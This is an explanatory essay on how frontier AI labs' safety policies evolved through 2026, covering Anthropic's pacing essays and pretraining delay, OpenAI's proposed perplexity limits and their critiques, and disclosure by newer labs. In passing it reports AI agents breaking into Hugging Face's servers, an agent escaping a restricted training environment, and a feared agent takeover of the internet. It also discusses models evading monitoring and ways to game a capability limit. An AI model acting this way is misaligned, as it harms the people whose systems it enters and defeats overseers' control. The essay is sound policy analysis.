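The policies had some practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step two months later for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, or the two companies' models may have reached the same level of ability at about the same time. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on safety tests and published one only in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had complained.

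Exceptions to safety rules have spread between labs along with the rules themselves. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little if the danger already exists elsewhere. But if every lab has such an exception, the least careful lab can lead all the others to lower their standards.

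In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were not ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it believes it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks from its models. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead so fast.

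Anthropic repeated this argument later in the year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. Competition seems to be the main reason for the change. Anthropic also had a more technical reason. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a firm promise to stop hard to apply.

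### The six-week delay

On 12 September 2026, seven months after weakening that promise, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. He worried that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

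He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. It also began to publish figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on how much of its AI research AI does, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute.

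Amodei had other possible motives. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that his essay appeared days after an employee quit over safety. A company that is ahead also gains if everyone slows down. But Anthropic was two months from going public, when most chief executives would avoid telling investors that their industry should grow more slowly.

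Anthropic acted on its own again in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), quoting Amodei's second essay, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones.

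Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

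Both can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic could lose up to six weeks of its lead over OpenAI, but the world would gain much less time than that. Other labs are still working, and Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime, so the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, even though it sounds more modest, because it would apply to one model after another. Each delay would also postpone that model's use in developing the next one.

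| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI development accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that favours much stronger measures. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, an American slowdown could not last nearly as long as Lifland thinks necessary unless China slowed down too.

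Outsiders can't yet be sure the delay is a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company had also moved researchers from improving capabilities to safety. The embedded evaluators should be able to tell whether Anthropic originally planned to start the next run in November, and it would be useful if Anthropic let them share the answer.

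### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objections

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman argue that labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

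The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a pretrained model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid labs from training models below a certain perplexity.

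Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in late November. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety, said this was more than Anthropic had shared. Anthropic, an OpenAI spinout, followed its parent lab's example and released its own curve on 4 December.

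Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three problems with this one.

1. Perplexity misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan's figures, as reported by 凤凰网, show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
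2. A lab could make its perplexity look worse without making its model less capable.
3. Labs that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the second problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* by pointing out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Suppose tokens containing that letter make up 0.5% of a test text, and a lab trains its model to give each of them a probability of *e*^−100. The average loss rises by about 0.5 and the perplexity by about 65%, though the model can still do almost everything it could before. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would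 be better than none and could work alongside other measures.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as performance. These additions would make a limit harder to evade but also harder to agree on, because no two labs measure them in the same way. Each company might also prefer a measure that would stop its rival first. The companies' published curves don't show which measure that would be, partly because perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

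Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he explained why he was sharing OpenAI's figures, which is fairly direct evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. But both companies were responding to the same alarming incidents and to the prospect of new laws, and 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other labs had joined an earlier call in July. So far the exchange has made the companies more open about how fast they are moving but has slowed them very little.

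### What the newer safety-minded labs disclose

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has taken almost no part in this exchange. It has published no safety framework, test results or figures on its use of compute. Its secrecy may reduce racing, since competitors have no product to match. But OpenAI's reaction to a rumour in 2022 suggests that a secret project can also make rivals hurry, and the announcement that SSI would increase its compute tenfold gave them a reason to worry.

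Thinking Machines has been much more open. It had outsiders test Inkling 2 Small, and it has published sabotage tests. It has not publicly promised to stop at a particular level of danger, but this is less urgent because its models are well behind the frontier.

The law requires little of either company. California requires a published safety framework only from developers that have trained a model above its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Inkling is far below the compute threshold. SSI could train a model far above it and still not have to publish a framework, because it has no revenue. Amodei's proposed federal law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, so it would apply to a lab like SSI before it released anything. Most existing safety tests take place shortly before a product launch,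 which SSI may not attempt for years.
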